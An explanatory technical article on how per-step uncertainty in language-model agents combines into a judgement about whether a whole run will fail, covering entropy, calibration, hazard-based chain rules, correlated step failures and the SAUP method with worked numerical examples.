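# Uncertainty propagation across the steps of AI agents: SAUP, UProp and the theory behind them

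## Agents, trajectories and the uncertainty of a single step

A language-model agent works on a task by acting, reading the result, and acting again, in a run of many steps. Uncertainty propagation is the problem of turning the model's uncertainty at each step into a judgement about the whole run, usually about how likely it is to fail. Most methods for estimating a language model's uncertainty were developed for single questions with single answers, but *SAUP* (Zhao, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) and *UProp* (Duan, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2025) each propose a method for whole runs.

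A step is one round of reasoning and action, and the observation the agent gets back. A trajectory is the full sequence of steps, from the request to the final answer or action.

### One run, step by step

*AgentBench* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2023) tests agents in eight environments. One is a Linux machine that the agent operates by typing commands. At every turn the model writes a short thought and then runs a command, gives an answer, or declares the task finished. The machine's output becomes part of the model's input for the next turn. By default the agent has eight turns, and a run that needs more counts as a failure.

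Duan and colleagues give the example of an agent asked to find an executable file named `echo-love`. The agent first runs `which echo-love` and gets no output. `which` searches only a fixed list of directories, the PATH, so an empty result rules out only those directories. The agent correctly infers that the file may be elsewhere and starts a broader search.

Suppose the agent had taken the empty result as proof that the file does not exist. It might next check the name for typing errors, then look for a package to install, then answer that there is no such file. Each step is reasonable given that belief, and the model might assign each a high probability, even though the run went wrong when the agent misread the empty result. *FALAT* (2026), which presents a method for tracing failures back to their source, similarly notes that after an early mistake, many later steps can look reasonable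 locally and still carry the error forward. Runs can also be much longer than eight rounds. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) describes runs of dozens or even hundreds of steps in which one early decision introduces the error that makes the task fail.

But an agent can recover from an early mistake. Liu and colleagues show two runs of one household task, in which the agent must put a clean bar of soap on a countertop. OpenAI's GPT-4 searched four cabinets, two sinks and the toilet, found no soap, and declared the task failed. The environment did not accept that as an action. The model then looked at the countertop, found the soap there, washed it and put it back. Liu and colleagues suspect that it had initially assumed the soap must be somewhere else. In the other run, the older GPT-3.5 Turbo opened the first cabinet, closed it, and tried to examine the second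 cabinet without first going there. The environment returned the state of the first cabinet, so the model opened that cabinet again, found the same cloth inside, closed it, and repeated these steps until the run ended.

At step t, the model produces an output yₜ from the history hₜ₋₁, which consists of the request, the earlier outputs and the observations. The model defines a probability distribution p(yₜ | hₜ₋₁) over possible outputs, and a per-step uncertainty is a number that describes this distribution or a sample from it. The history includes any earlier mistakes, so after a mistake the number describes how predictable the next output is given a history that contains the mistake. In a loop like the one with the cabinet, the next words may well become very predictable, and the per-step uncertainty would then fall while the run fails.

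### Entropy and mutual information

If an outcome has probability p, its surprise is −log₂ p, in units called bits. That is 1 bit for a probability of one half, 2 bits for one quarter and 0 for a certainty. Entropy is the average surprise:

H(Y) = −Σ p(y) log₂ p(y)

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. A coin that lands heads nine times in ten has about 0.47 bits, because heads is hardly surprising and tails, though surprising, is rare. A two-headed coin has an entropy of zero.

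Mutual information is the amount by which knowing one outcome lowers the entropy of another:

I(X; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | X)

Here H(Y | X) is the entropy that remains in Y, on average, for someone who knows X. Suppose a person tosses a fair coin behind a screen and an assistant calls out the result. If the assistant is always right, the call removes the whole bit of entropy, and the mutual information between call and coin is 1 bit. If the assistant guesses at random, it is 0. If the assistant is right nine times in ten, 0.47 bits of entropy remain and the mutual information is 0.53 bits. (Papers on language models usually take natural logarithms, which changes the unit and nothing else.)

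### Four ways to put a number on a step

The cheapest estimate comes from token probabilities. A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and it assigns a probability to each token given the text so far. The probability of a whole output is the product of these. Take a short command of three tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5. The product is 0.36 and the surprise is 1.47 bits. A command of ten tokens, each with probability 0.9, has a product of 0.35 and a surprise of 1.52 bits, although no single token in it was in much doubt. Dividing by the number of tokens L gives the length-normalised score:

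u = −(1/L) Σ log₂ p(zᵢ | z₁, …, zᵢ₋₁, h)

The short command now gets 0.49 bits per token and the long one 0.15. Zhao and colleagues use a score of this kind in their experiments, computed over the tokens of the thought and the action together. Their printed formula lacks the minus sign and equates a product of probabilities with a sum of logarithms. Read literally, it would give higher values to more certain steps.

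Length normalisation only partly removes the effect of length on an uncertainty score. In their survey *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, which also reports experiments, Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) warn that a score correlated with length can look predictive only because correctness also varies with length. This is a particular risk for agents because some runs are much longer than others.

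A token score describes one output. Predictive entropy takes in the alternatives as well: it is the entropy of the whole distribution p(y | h). Nobody can compute it exactly, because the number of possible outputs grows exponentially with their length. The usual way round is to draw N outputs from the model for the same input and average their surprise:

H(Y | h) ≈ −(1/N) Σ log₂ p(y⁽ⁱ⁾ | h)

Suppose that in the `echo-love` task the model opens with `which` half of the time, and with `find` and `locate` a quarter of the time each. The true entropy is 1.5 bits. Four samples that come out as `which` three times and `find` once give an estimate of 1.25 bits. More samples would bring the estimate closer to the true value but would require more calls to the model. Duan and colleagues draw ten samples per step by default.

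Both scores treat different wordings as different outcomes. Lin and colleagues give the example of "Paris", "It's Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris", three strings that give the same answer. Suppose their probabilities are 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2, and "Lyon" has the remaining 0.1. The entropy over strings is 1.85 bits, which suggests considerable doubt. Semantic entropy groups the outputs by meaning and adds up the probabilities within each group before computing the entropy. Paris then has probability 0.9 and Lyon 0.1, and the entropy is 0.47 bits.

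Semantic entropy also depends on how the groups are weighted. The definition of entropy weights each group by its probability, which gives the 0.47 bits. The formula that Duan and colleagues print weights every group equally, and it gives 1.74 bits on these numbers because Lyon, though unlikely, counts as much as Paris.

For agents, the harder problem is deciding when two outputs are equivalent. Lin and colleagues point out that two actions, unlike two sentences, must be compared by what they do in the task at hand as well as by what they mean. For example, the commands `rm -r ./build` and `rm -r /build` differ by one character but delete different directories.

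The fourth estimate comes from asking the model how confident it is. If it answers 80%, the uncertainty is 1 − 0.8 = 0.2. This works even with commercial models that hide their token probabilities. A variant called P(True), which Zhao and colleagues include among their baselines, involves prompting the agent to assess its own answer. However, the stated confidence is itself generated text and need not match how often the model is right. Lin and colleagues cite evidence that training on human feedback, a standard stage in making chat models, can make such reports less reliable and more overconfident.

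### Missing knowledge and plain chance

High uncertainty at a step can be epistemic, meaning it comes from missing knowledge, or aleatoric, meaning it comes from chance or from ambiguity in the task. More information can reduce epistemic uncertainty, but more information about the world does not remove aleatoric uncertainty. The distinction affects what an agent should do next, since a missing fact is a reason to look it up and an ambiguous request is a reason to ask the user.

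The standard way to separate them imagines many possible models instead of one. Let θ stand for a model's parameters, the numbers that training sets, and suppose there is a probability distribution over the values of θ that fit the training data. Then, in the form that Lin and colleagues give,

H(E_θ[p(y | x, θ)]) = E_θ[H(p(y | x, θ))] + I(y; θ | x)

where E_θ means the average over possible parameters. On the left is the entropy of the averaged prediction, the total uncertainty. The first term on the right is the aleatoric part, the entropy that each model still has on its own, averaged over models. The last term is the epistemic part: the mutual information between the output and the parameters, which measures how much the possible models disagree.

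For example, if a coin is known to be fair, every candidate model predicts 50% heads, so the total uncertainty is 1 bit and all of it is aleatoric. If a coin is either two-headed or two-tailed, with even odds, the averaged prediction is still 50% heads and the total is still 1 bit. But each candidate model is certain of the result, so all of the uncertainty is epistemic, and a single toss removes it. If a coin lands on one side nine times in ten, and either side is equally likely to be the favoured one, the total of 1 bit divides into 0.47 bits of aleatoric uncertainty and 0.53 bits of epistemic uncertainty.

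A deployed language model has one fixed set of parameters, θ. With no other parameter settings to compare, the mutual information is zero by construction, so the formula counts all the uncertainty as aleatoric, even the part due to lack of knowledge. Drawing more samples from the model improves the estimate of its own entropy but gives no information about what a differently trained model would have predicted. Researchers have tried substitutes, such as ensembles of variants of one model, retrained with little compute, and small classifiers that take the model's internal activations as input. Lin and colleagues treat these as proxies and note that the split between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty depends on the class of models one chooses to average over.

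### Calibration and ranking

Two standard tests evaluate an agent's uncertainty score, and a score can pass one while failing the other.

Calibration is agreement between stated confidence and observed frequency. If Y = 1 means success and c is the stated confidence, a calibrated estimate satisfies Pr(Y = 1 | c = p) = p, so claims made with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. The usual summary is the expected calibration error, which groups predictions into bins by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy across bins, weighting each bin by the number of predictions in it.

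AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a randomly chosen failed run gets a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen successful one, with ties counting half. It depends only on the order of the scores. Random scores give 0.5 on average, and scores that rank every failed run above every successful one give 1.

Here are six invented runs with two invented scores, each meant as a probability of failure.

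| Run | Outcome | Score A | Score B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | success | 2% | 50% |
| 2 | success | 3% | 50% |
| 3 | success | 5% | 50% |
| 4 | failure | 6% | 50% |
| 5 | failure | 8% | 50% |
| 6 | failure | 10% | 50% |

Score A ranks the runs perfectly. In all nine pairs of one failure and one success, the failure has the higher score, so the AUROC is 1. But the scores are poorly calibrated as probabilities of failure, since they average under 6% and half of the runs failed. With all six runs in one bin, the calibration error is about 44 percentage points. Score B has no calibration error here because it matches the overall failure rate, but its AUROC is 0.5 because it doesn't help tell one run from another.

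The difference matters when a user acts on the score. If a user relied on score A and halted every run with more than a 20% chance of failure, they would halt none of these, and three would fail. A threshold of 5.5% would have caught all three, but the user could only learn that from past runs with known outcomes. An entropy, such as 0.49 bits per token, can't be read as a chance of failure until someone fits a conversion. The main results for both SAUP and UProp are AUROC figures, which measure how well a score ranks runs.

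### From step numbers to a run

Suppose the agent has finished, and its three steps had uncertainties of 1.5, 0.2 and 0.1 bits. The run looks safe if we judge it by the last step's 0.1, but the mean is 0.6 and the maximum is 1.5. The last step's figure may be the fairest if the first step was a choice between two commands that would both have worked, but it is badly misleading if the first step was a guess that every later step depended on. We cannot tell which case applies from the three numbers alone.

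In an example from Zhao and colleagues, a user has camera footage of a neighbour entering her garage and asks an agent whether the footage can serve as evidence in court. The agent searches for surveillance law, finds a definition that mentions crime prevention, and concludes that the footage qualifies. It never looks into privacy law or the rules on admissibility. An uncertainty estimate based on the final step alone could easily be low, because the conclusion follows from the little that the agent had read. Zhao and colleagues ask how much each step's uncertainty should count in the total, given how the run was going at the time. Duan and colleagues ask how much uncertainty a decision should inherit from the decisions before it. Both questions concern how to combine the uncertainties of individual steps into one estimate for the whole run.

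## What probability theory says about combining steps

If a task takes 20 steps and each step succeeds 95% of the time, independently of the others, the whole task succeeds 0.95²⁰ ≈ 36% of the time. People often use this product rule to explain why agents do badly on long tasks. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn it around to ask how long a task an agent can manage. With a success rate of p per step, the longest task that the agent completes with probability s has about

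ln(s) / ln(p)

steps. For even odds of success, that is about 14 steps at 95% per step and 69 steps at 99%.

Sinha and colleagues state the rule's two assumptions: every step has the same chance of success whatever happened before it, and a single mistake is enough to fail the task. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of work on long-running agents, calls independent compounding "a useful null model, not an empirically confirmed law".

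The rule can be far off. *APIFlow-Bench* (2026) tests agents on chains of requests to simulated web services. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 passed 94.9% of the subtasks when it did each one alone, which predicts a pass rate of 35% for chains of 20, but it passed 72.7%. Part of the gap comes from the grading, which covers only the last subtask and the earlier checks that later work depends on, so some mistakes don't affect the result. *APIFlow-Bench* also suggests that a model that handles the early part of a chain tends to handle the rest, in which case both of the rule's assumptions fail here.

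### The chain rule

Probability theory has an exact product that does not need independence. Let Yₜ be 1 if step t succeeds and 0 if it fails, and suppose that no failed step can be repaired, so that the task succeeds only if every step does. Lin and colleagues define the hazard of step t as the probability that it fails, given that every earlier step succeeded:

λₜ = Pr(Yₜ = 0 | Y₁ = … = Yₜ₋₁ = 1)

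The probability R that a task of T steps succeeds is then

R = (1 − λ₁)(1 − λ₂) … (1 − λ_T)

This holds however the steps depend on one another. Suppose 900 of 1,000 runs get through the first step, and 855 of those 900 also get through the second. The success rate is 900/1,000 × 855/900 = 855/1,000. Each numerator cancels the next denominator, so the product is always the fraction of runs that get through every step.

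The hazard counts only runs that have gone well so far, while a step's overall failure rate also counts runs that had already gone wrong. *Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents* (Li, 2026) shows how much this difference matters for guarantees. Suppose a developer can guarantee that each of 20 steps fails at most 5% of the time. If the guarantee holds among runs that have gone well so far, the 95% success rates can be multiplied, and the task succeeds at least about 36% of the time. If it holds only across all runs, the failure rates can only be added, and they total 100%, so the task has no guaranteed success rate above zero. Standard methods for attaching guarantees to a model's predictions give the weaker, overall kind.

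Hazards are also harder to estimate than overall rates, because the estimate for each step can use only runs with no earlier mistakes. If 90% of the remaining runs survive each step, about 135 out of 1,000 reach step 20 without a mistake. A hazard of 10% estimated from those 135 runs has a standard error of about 2.6 percentage points, and the standard error keeps growing at later steps.

The average hazard across many tasks can fall even when the hazard within each task stays constant. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent's hazard is constant per minute of the time a human would need, which would give each agent a half-life. In 2026 Ord revised this and concluded that hazards fall as a task goes on. But Ruiqi Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that a curve of success rates against task length cannot establish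 that hazards fall within individual tasks. Suppose half of all tasks are easy, with a hazard of 1% at every step, and half are hard, with a hazard of 20% at every step. The average hazard at the first step is 10.5%. By the eleventh step most of the hard runs have failed, so the average among the surviving runs is 3%.

### Calibrated steps that do not multiply

An agent usually reports a confidence at each step. Lin and colleagues prove that multiplying these confidences can give a wrong result even when every step is perfectly calibrated. Their Proposition 1 uses an agent with two steps whose outcomes both depend on the same toss of a fair coin.

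In one version, both steps succeed on heads and both fail on tails. Each step succeeds half the time, so an agent that always reports 50% is calibrated at each step. The product of its confidences is 25%, but the task succeeds 50% of the time. In the other version, the first step succeeds on heads and the second on tails. The agent is still calibrated at each step and the product is still 25%, but the task never succeeds.

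The confidences are the same in both versions, so no formula that uses only the confidences can be right for both. The missing information is how the outcomes depend on each other. For two steps with overall success rates p₁ and p₂, a single correlation ρ supplies it:

Pr(both succeed) = p₁p₂ + ρ √(p₁(1 − p₁)) √(p₂(1 − p₂))

Two steps that each have a success rate of 0.9, with a correlation of 0.5 between them, have a joint success rate of 0.81 + 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.855, where each 0.3 is √(0.9 × 0.1). In 1,000 runs, that gives the following counts.

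| Outcome | Independent steps | Correlation 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Both steps succeed | 810 | 855 |
| Only the first succeeds | 90 | 45 |
| Only the second succeeds | 90 | 45 |
| Both steps fail | 10 | 55 |

Both columns contain 200 failed steps. When the steps are independent, 190 runs fail, but when they are correlated, only 145 do, because more of the failed steps occur in the same runs.

For fixed step success rates, positive dependence between steps means that multiplying the rates underestimates the chance that all steps succeed. Many readers will expect the opposite, because an agent whose early mistakes lead to more mistakes sounds worse than one whose mistakes are unrelated.

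### Why early errors do not make the product too high

The correlated column includes the harm that early errors do to later steps. After a successful first step, the second succeeds in 855 of 900 runs, or 95%. After a failed first step, it succeeds in only 45 of 100. But the second step's overall success rate is fixed at 90%, so a lower rate after failures requires a higher rate after successes. Only the rate after successes affects how often the whole task succeeds, because a run whose first step failed has already failed.

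Suppose we instead fix the second step's success rate at 90% after a successful first step and 50% after a failed one. The task still succeeds 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of the time, as it would if early errors did no harm. But the second step's overall success rate falls to 86%, so multiplying the two steps' overall rates gives 77%, which is again too low.

Sinha and colleagues gave models a dictionary that pairs words with numbers. At each turn, the model had to look up a word and add its number to a running total. When the researchers planted errors in the record of the model's earlier answers, accuracy at turn 100 fell, and it fell further the more errors they planted. Models that reason at length before answering largely escaped this effect. The effect cannot lower the task success rate that Sinha and colleagues report, because they count a task as a success only if the model makes no mistakes,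 and a model that has made no mistakes has none of its own to be misled by. Accuracy also declined when the record was long but free of errors, and this decline can lower the success rate because it raises the hazard.

The opposite claim does appear in print. Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026), in *Beyond pass@1*, argue that positively correlated errors push task success below the product. For T steps with failure rate ε and covariance c between any two failures, they give an upper limit of

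exp(−εT − cT(T − 1)/2)

The coin that governs both steps is a counterexample. With ε = 1/2, c = 1/4 and T = 2, the limit is 0.29, but the task succeeds half of the time. Khanal and colleagues are right that correlation makes the number of failures per run more variable, but more variation around the same average can mean more runs with no failures as well as more runs with many. They also recommend that developers prioritize reducing the correlation over reducing the failure rate. If the step success rates stayed the same, following that advice would usually make a task that needs every step to succeed harder to complete.

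Positive dependence helps a chain of necessary steps, but it makes failure more likely when steps back each other up. Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026) make this distinction in *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, and Li proves a similar result. Suppose the two steps in the table are two reviewers checking the same piece of code, and a bug gets through only if both miss it. Independent reviewers would let 1% of bugs through, while reviewers with a correlation of 0.5 would let 5.5% through. The dependence is likely to be strong when both reviewers are copies of one model.

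### More than two steps

With three or more steps, knowing every step's success rate and the correlation between every pair is no longer enough to determine how often the task fails. Li constructs two sets of probabilities for three steps. In both, each step succeeds half the time and each pair of steps has a correlation of 0.08. The task fails 73% of the time in one case and 96% in the other, compared with 87.5% if the steps were independent.

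The second case also shows that the phrase "positive dependence" can mislead. Every pair of steps is positively correlated, yet the product overestimates the chance that the task succeeds, because the third step succeeds only 15% of the time after two successes, compared with 50% overall. The task's chance of success depends on how likely each step is to succeed when all the earlier steps have succeeded.

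Proposition 2 of Lin and colleagues measures exactly that. Let pₖ be the overall success rate of step k and qₖ = 1 − λₖ its success rate after a clean record. The error of the product is

R − p₁p₂…p_T = Σₖ₌₂ᵀ (q₁…qₖ₋₁)(qₖ − pₖ)(pₖ₊₁…p_T)

Each term is the difference that a clean record makes at one step, multiplied by probabilities. The difference itself is

qₖ − pₖ = ρₖ √(pₖ(1 − pₖ)) √((1 − Rₖ₋₁)/Rₖ₋₁)

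where Rₖ₋₁ is the probability of a clean record before step k and ρₖ is the correlation between having one and succeeding at step k. In the two-step example, ρ₂ is 0.5, the first square root is 0.3 and the second is 1/3. The difference is therefore 0.05, and 0.9 × 0.05 gives the error of 0.045 found above. If no ρₖ is negative, the product is never too high. Lin and colleagues measured positive values of ρₖ in simulated household tasks, and there the product was indeed too low.

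The last square root grows as clean runs become rarer. It is 1/3 when 90% of runs are still clean, 1 when 50% are, and 3 when 10% are. A weak correlation can therefore produce a large error late in a long task.

The multiplying probabilities are at most 1, so dropping them gives an upper limit on the error:

|R − p₁p₂…p_T| ≤ Σₖ₌₂ᵀ |qₖ − pₖ|

This limit is only useful for short tasks or very weak correlations. Lin and colleagues work out the case of 20 steps that each succeed 90% of the time. The factors that multiply the correlations add up to 7.97, so a correlation of about 0.13 at every step puts the limit above 1. Two probabilities can't differ by more than 1, so the limit then gives no information. The equation for the error still holds, but using it requires an estimate of every qₖ, and multiplying those estimates gives R directly.

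It is also possible to ask what follows from the step success rates alone. Bhardwaj and colleagues use the classical Fréchet–Hoeffding bounds, which are the tightest possible:

max(0, p₁ + … + p_T − (T − 1)) ≤ R ≤ min(p₁, …, p_T)

The success rate is highest when all the failures fall in the same runs, and lowest when they overlap as little as possible. If 20 steps each fail in 5% of runs and no two fail in the same run, every run fails. The success rate for 20 steps at 95% can therefore be anything from 0% to 95%, and it is 36% if the steps are independent.

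Data on which steps succeed together narrow the range of possible success rates for the whole pipeline. For a four-stage pipeline, Bhardwaj and colleagues could guarantee only a 25% success rate from data on single stages and pairs. Adding data on groups of three raised the guarantee to 41%.

### Reported confidences

The p₁, p₂ and so on in these formulas are success rates across many runs. An agent's confidence cₜ varies from run to run. Calibration at each step ensures that cₜ equals pₜ on average, but says nothing about the average of a product. Lin and colleagues therefore split the error of the confidence product into two parts:

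c₁c₂…c_T − R = (c₁c₂…c_T − p₁p₂…p_T) − (R − p₁p₂…p_T)

The first part is the gap between the confidences and the success rates, and the second is the effect of dependence between outcomes. The two can offset each other. If an agent reports 95% confidence at each of 20 steps but succeeds at only 90% of them, the product of its confidences is 36%, while the product of the true rates is 12%. Positive dependence between steps would raise the actual success rate above 12% and make the overconfidence look smaller, so it cannot explain a confidence product that is much too high. In one experiment with chains of questions, Lin and colleagues put the first part at about 0.47 on average and the second at about 0.05.

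Step confidences that vary with task difficulty can even correct for dependence between steps. In the earlier mixture of easy and hard tasks, steps succeed 99% and 80% of the time. If steps are independent within each task, 41% of all 20-step runs succeed. An agent that reports the overall average of 89.5% at every step is calibrated, but the product of its confidences is 11%. An agent that can tell the two kinds of task apart and reports 99% or 80% is also calibrated at each step, and its product averages the correct 41%. Calibration at each step is therefore no evidence that the product can be trusted.

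The second agent does better because its confidence reflects the kind of run it is in. Lin and colleagues suggest estimating the hazard λₜ(hₜ₋₁), the probability, given the current run's history, that the next step will be the first to fail. This is harder to estimate than ordinary step confidence, partly because an earlier error may have left no visible sign in the history.

### When a failed step can be repaired

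Everything so far assumes that one failed step makes the whole task fail. This isn't true of an agent that retries failed commands or revises its plan. For such an agent, multiplying the steps' success rates can greatly underestimate the chance of completing the task, even without correlation between steps.

Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, illustrate this with a model in which a run is clean, contaminated by an error, or irreversibly failed. At each step, a clean run has a 3% chance of becoming contaminated, and a contaminated run has a 5% chance of failing and a chance r of recovering. Without recovery, about 5% of runs are still clean after 100 steps (0.97¹⁰⁰), and about 11% have not yet failed. If r is 25%, both figures rise to about 60%. Wang and colleagues chose these numbers for illustration, but they show how strongly the result can depend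 on recovery, which the product rule leaves out.

Tran-Truong and Le (2026), in *Measuring the Unmeasurable*, fit a model of this general type to records of real runs. Their chain moves between working states until it reaches success or failure, where it stays. Tran-Truong and Le assume that the next state depends only on the current one, and they warn that the results mean little unless checks show that this assumption fits the data. It would fit badly if, for instance, an agent's chance of recovering depended on how long it had been acting on a false belief, and the states did not record that.

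The chain rule still applies when an agent can repair its mistakes, but "failure" has to be defined differently. Wang and colleagues define it as the first moment at which the run fails for good, rather than the first mistake. The hazards then combine by multiplication as before, though someone has to decide when a run can no longer recover.

### What counts as a failed step

The formulas work for any definition of step success, but the meaning of the results depends on the definition. Sinha and colleagues count a turn as correct if the model adds the right number to its previous total, even if that total was already wrong. Suppose a model makes one error at turn 5 and then adds correctly up to turn 100. Only one turn failed by this definition, but 96 failed if a turn is correct only when the total is right. The same runs are flawless under both definitions, but the correlation between steps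 is far higher under the second. A measured correlation is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how the researchers labelled the steps.

Lin and colleagues also consider a "survival" label, which counts a step as a success if the run can still end in success after it. Under this label, the task succeeds exactly when every step does, even if the agent makes mistakes and repairs them. For example, GPT-4 wrongly gave up on finding the soap and then found it on the countertop. Giving up would count as a success because the agent could still complete the task.

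Lin and colleagues write that the survival label fixes the problem that calibrated step confidences can multiply to the wrong confidence for the whole task. It does so in only one of their two coin examples. In the version where the task never succeeds, no run can be saved after the first step, so that step's label is always 0 and a confidence of 50% is no longer calibrated. In the version where both steps succeed on heads, the labels do not change. Confidences of 50% are still calibrated at both steps and multiply to 25%, although the task succeeds half of the time.

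With the survival label, multiplying one minus the hazard at each step again gives the true success rate. Multiplying the overall success rates, meaning the share of all runs that have not failed by each step, can give a much lower figure because a failed run counts as a failure at every later step too. With a constant hazard of 5% over 20 steps, this share is 95% after the first step, 90% after the second and 36% after the last. The true success rate is therefore 36%, but multiplying all 20 shares gives about 0.002%.

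The label is also hard to obtain in practice. It can't be determined from a single step, because whether success is still possible depends on what could happen next. Researchers can restart the agent many times from the same point and count how often it succeeds, but this takes a lot of compute, and a few failed attempts do not prove that success was impossible. Estimating the chance of success from a given point is also the problem that a trajectory score is supposed to solve.

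### Adding entropies

Entropies have a chain rule of their own, in which the terms are added. For actions aₜ and observations oₜ, starting from a request s₀,

H(a₁, o₁, …, a_T, o_T | s₀) = Σₜ [H(aₜ | hₜ₋₁) + H(oₜ | hₜ₋₁, aₜ)]

where each entropy on the right is an average over possible histories. As Lin and colleagues point out, the observation terms are necessary. The histories contain observations, so the action terms alone do not add up to the entropy of the actions.

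The full sum is exact, but it measures how unpredictable a run is, which is different from how likely the run is to fail. If an agent chooses at random between two equally good commands at each of 20 steps, its actions add 20 bits of entropy even though it never fails. The actions add no entropy when an agent always fails because it is certain of the same wrong command every time.

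## How SAUP weights and averages step uncertainty

SAUP (Situation Awareness Uncertainty Propagation) weights the uncertainty of each step and averages the results into one trajectory score. Zhao and colleagues first described it in a December 2024 preprint, and Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025) published a revised version, *Uncertainty Propagation on LLM Agent*, at the ACL conference on computational linguistics. Both versions assume an agent that follows ReAct, a common framework where the model writes a thought, takes an action and reads an observation at every step.

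For a run of N steps on a question Q, the algorithm works as follows.

1. At each step n, compute the uncertainty Uₙ from the probabilities of the tokens in the thought and the action, normalised for length.
2. Measure the distance Dₐ between the question and the run so far, and the distance Dₒ between the action and the observation that came back.
3. Turn these distances, or the step's position in the run, into a situational weight Wₙ.
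4. After the last step, combine all the steps into one score:

U_agent = √[(1/N) Σ (WₙUₙ)²]

The formula takes the root mean square of the weighted uncertainties, which is the square root of the average of their squares. Any other per-step score could replace the token score, because the rest of the algorithm uses U only as a number.

The ACL version calls Dₐ the inquiry drift and Dₒ the inference gap. Its example of drift is an agent asked whether coffee can help with weight loss. The agent looks up caffeine and metabolism, then appetite suppression as a long-term strategy, then whether weight-loss programmes use coffee, and wrongly concludes that coffee is an effective way to lose weight. Token uncertainty is low at all five steps, but the drift is moderate at the third step and high at the fourth. The weights are meant to raise the score in such cases.

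Zhao and colleagues measure both distances with RoBERTa, a small language model. They use a copy trained on SQuAD v2, a set of questions paired with passages that may or may not contain the answer. Each distance is the inverse of the model's score.

### Four ways to set the weights

The variant SAUP-P gives more weight to steps closer to the final answer. SAUP-D weights each step by the sum of the two distances, Wₙ = Dₐ + Dₒ. SAUP-PD combines position and distance, with a factor to balance them. *LProp* (2026), which presents a later method, uses SAUP with the plain-distance weights as a baseline in its experiments.

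Early steps can be as informative as late ones. *GRUET* (2026) plots a model's uncertainty on SWE-bench, a set of real software problems. Failed runs usually had higher uncertainty than successful ones, and the difference was clearest in the first tenth and the last quarter of the run.

The last variant, SAUP-HMMD, uses a hidden Markov model. In such a model, an unobserved state changes from step to step with fixed probabilities, and each state makes some observed values more likely than others. The model estimates the probable state at each step from the observed values.

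In SAUP, the distances are the observed values, and the three hidden states are correct, moderately deviated and highly deviated trajectories. People label these states in a set of training runs. Zhao and colleagues prefer this model to larger neural networks because it needs fewer labelled runs.

The hidden Markov model lets earlier steps affect the current step's weight. In another example from the ACL version, an agent must find the birthplace of a state senator. Its searches fail, so it looks up Barack Obama and answers "Honolulu, Hawaii", which is wrong. At the final step the token uncertainty, the drift and the gap are all low, and a plain-distance weight would be low too. The hidden state is still "highly deviated" because of the earlier steps.

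Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that labelling is slow, expensive and prone to human error, and that the learned weights may not carry over to very complex settings. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) says that people who use a model through a commercial interface typically lack resources such as token probabilities and labelled runs.

### A worked example

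Suppose three steps have uncertainties of 0.2, 0.9 and 0.3. If every weight is 1, the score is

√[(0.04 + 0.81 + 0.09)/3] = 0.56

Now suppose the weights are 1, 0.5 and 2, because the second step stayed close to the question and the third wandered off. The weighted uncertainties are 0.2, 0.45 and 0.6, and the score is

√[(0.04 + 0.2025 + 0.36)/3] = 0.45

The second step's share of the total under the root falls from 86% to 34%, and the third step's rises from 10% to 60%. Doubling a step's weight quadruples its contribution to that total because the weights are squared.

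Since the formula multiplies W by U, a weight can only amplify uncertainty that the token score has already picked up. If an agent makes a confident mistake, with a U of 0.01, a weight of 3 raises the step's term to just 0.03. *TRACER* (Tayebati, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) avoids this in its own trajectory score by taking the largest of the token uncertainty and several scaled warning signs, such as repetition. A step in a loop can therefore get a high value even if its token uncertainty is low.

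### Whether the score accumulates

Zhao and colleagues criticize earlier methods for ignoring how uncertainty accumulates over a run. But with equal weights, SAUP gives a score of 0.2 both to a run of two steps at U = 0.2 and to a run of ten such steps. If 0.2 were each step's independent probability of failure, the product rule would give success rates of 64% for the short run and 11% for the long one.

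An extra step can lower the uncertainty score, even though under the product rule it can never raise the chance of success. In the worked example, adding a fourth step with an uncertainty of 0.1 lowers the equally weighted score from 0.56 to 0.49. An agent that keeps opening the same cabinet could therefore get a lower and lower score as its actions become more predictable, unless the weights rise fast enough to compensate.

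SAUP's formula resembles the textbook rule for propagating measurement errors. If someone calculates a quantity from several independent measurements with errors σₙ, the error of the result is approximately

σ = √[Σ (wₙσₙ)²]

This formula has no 1/N, so the error grows with the number of measurements. With weights of 1, two errors of 0.2 combine to 0.28 and ten combine to 0.63. Each weight wₙ is the rate at which the result changes with measurement n, and it follows from the calculation itself. SAUP's weights instead come from distances that Zhao and colleagues chose as stand-ins for the agent's situation, which they cannot observe directly. They designed SAUP's weighted average by judgement and tested it by experiment, but did not derive it from a law of how uncertainty propagates.

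Early drift can still affect later weights. Dₐ compares the question with the whole run so far, so early drift may keep later weights high, and the hidden Markov model can keep a run in a deviated state. But if the first step is a guess that stays on topic, its uncertainty does not affect later weights. It enters the score once, in that step's own term, however many later steps depend on the guess.

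With position weights, whether a longer run scores higher or lower depends on how W is defined, which neither version of the paper specifies. If W is the step's number, a run of two steps, each with an uncertainty of 0.2, scores 0.32, and a run of ten such steps scores 1.24. If W is the step's number divided by the length of the run, the two-step run scores 0.16 and the ten-step run scores 0.12.

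### Averages, sums and maxima

The table applies six ways of combining steps, all without situational weights, to the worked example and to the two runs with constant uncertainty.

| Rule | Steps at 0.2, 0.9, 0.3 | Two steps at 0.2 | Ten steps at 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 1.40 | 0.40 | 2.00 |
| Maximum | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Root mean square | 0.56 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Arithmetic mean | 0.47 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
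| Geometric mean | 0.38 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Last step only | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

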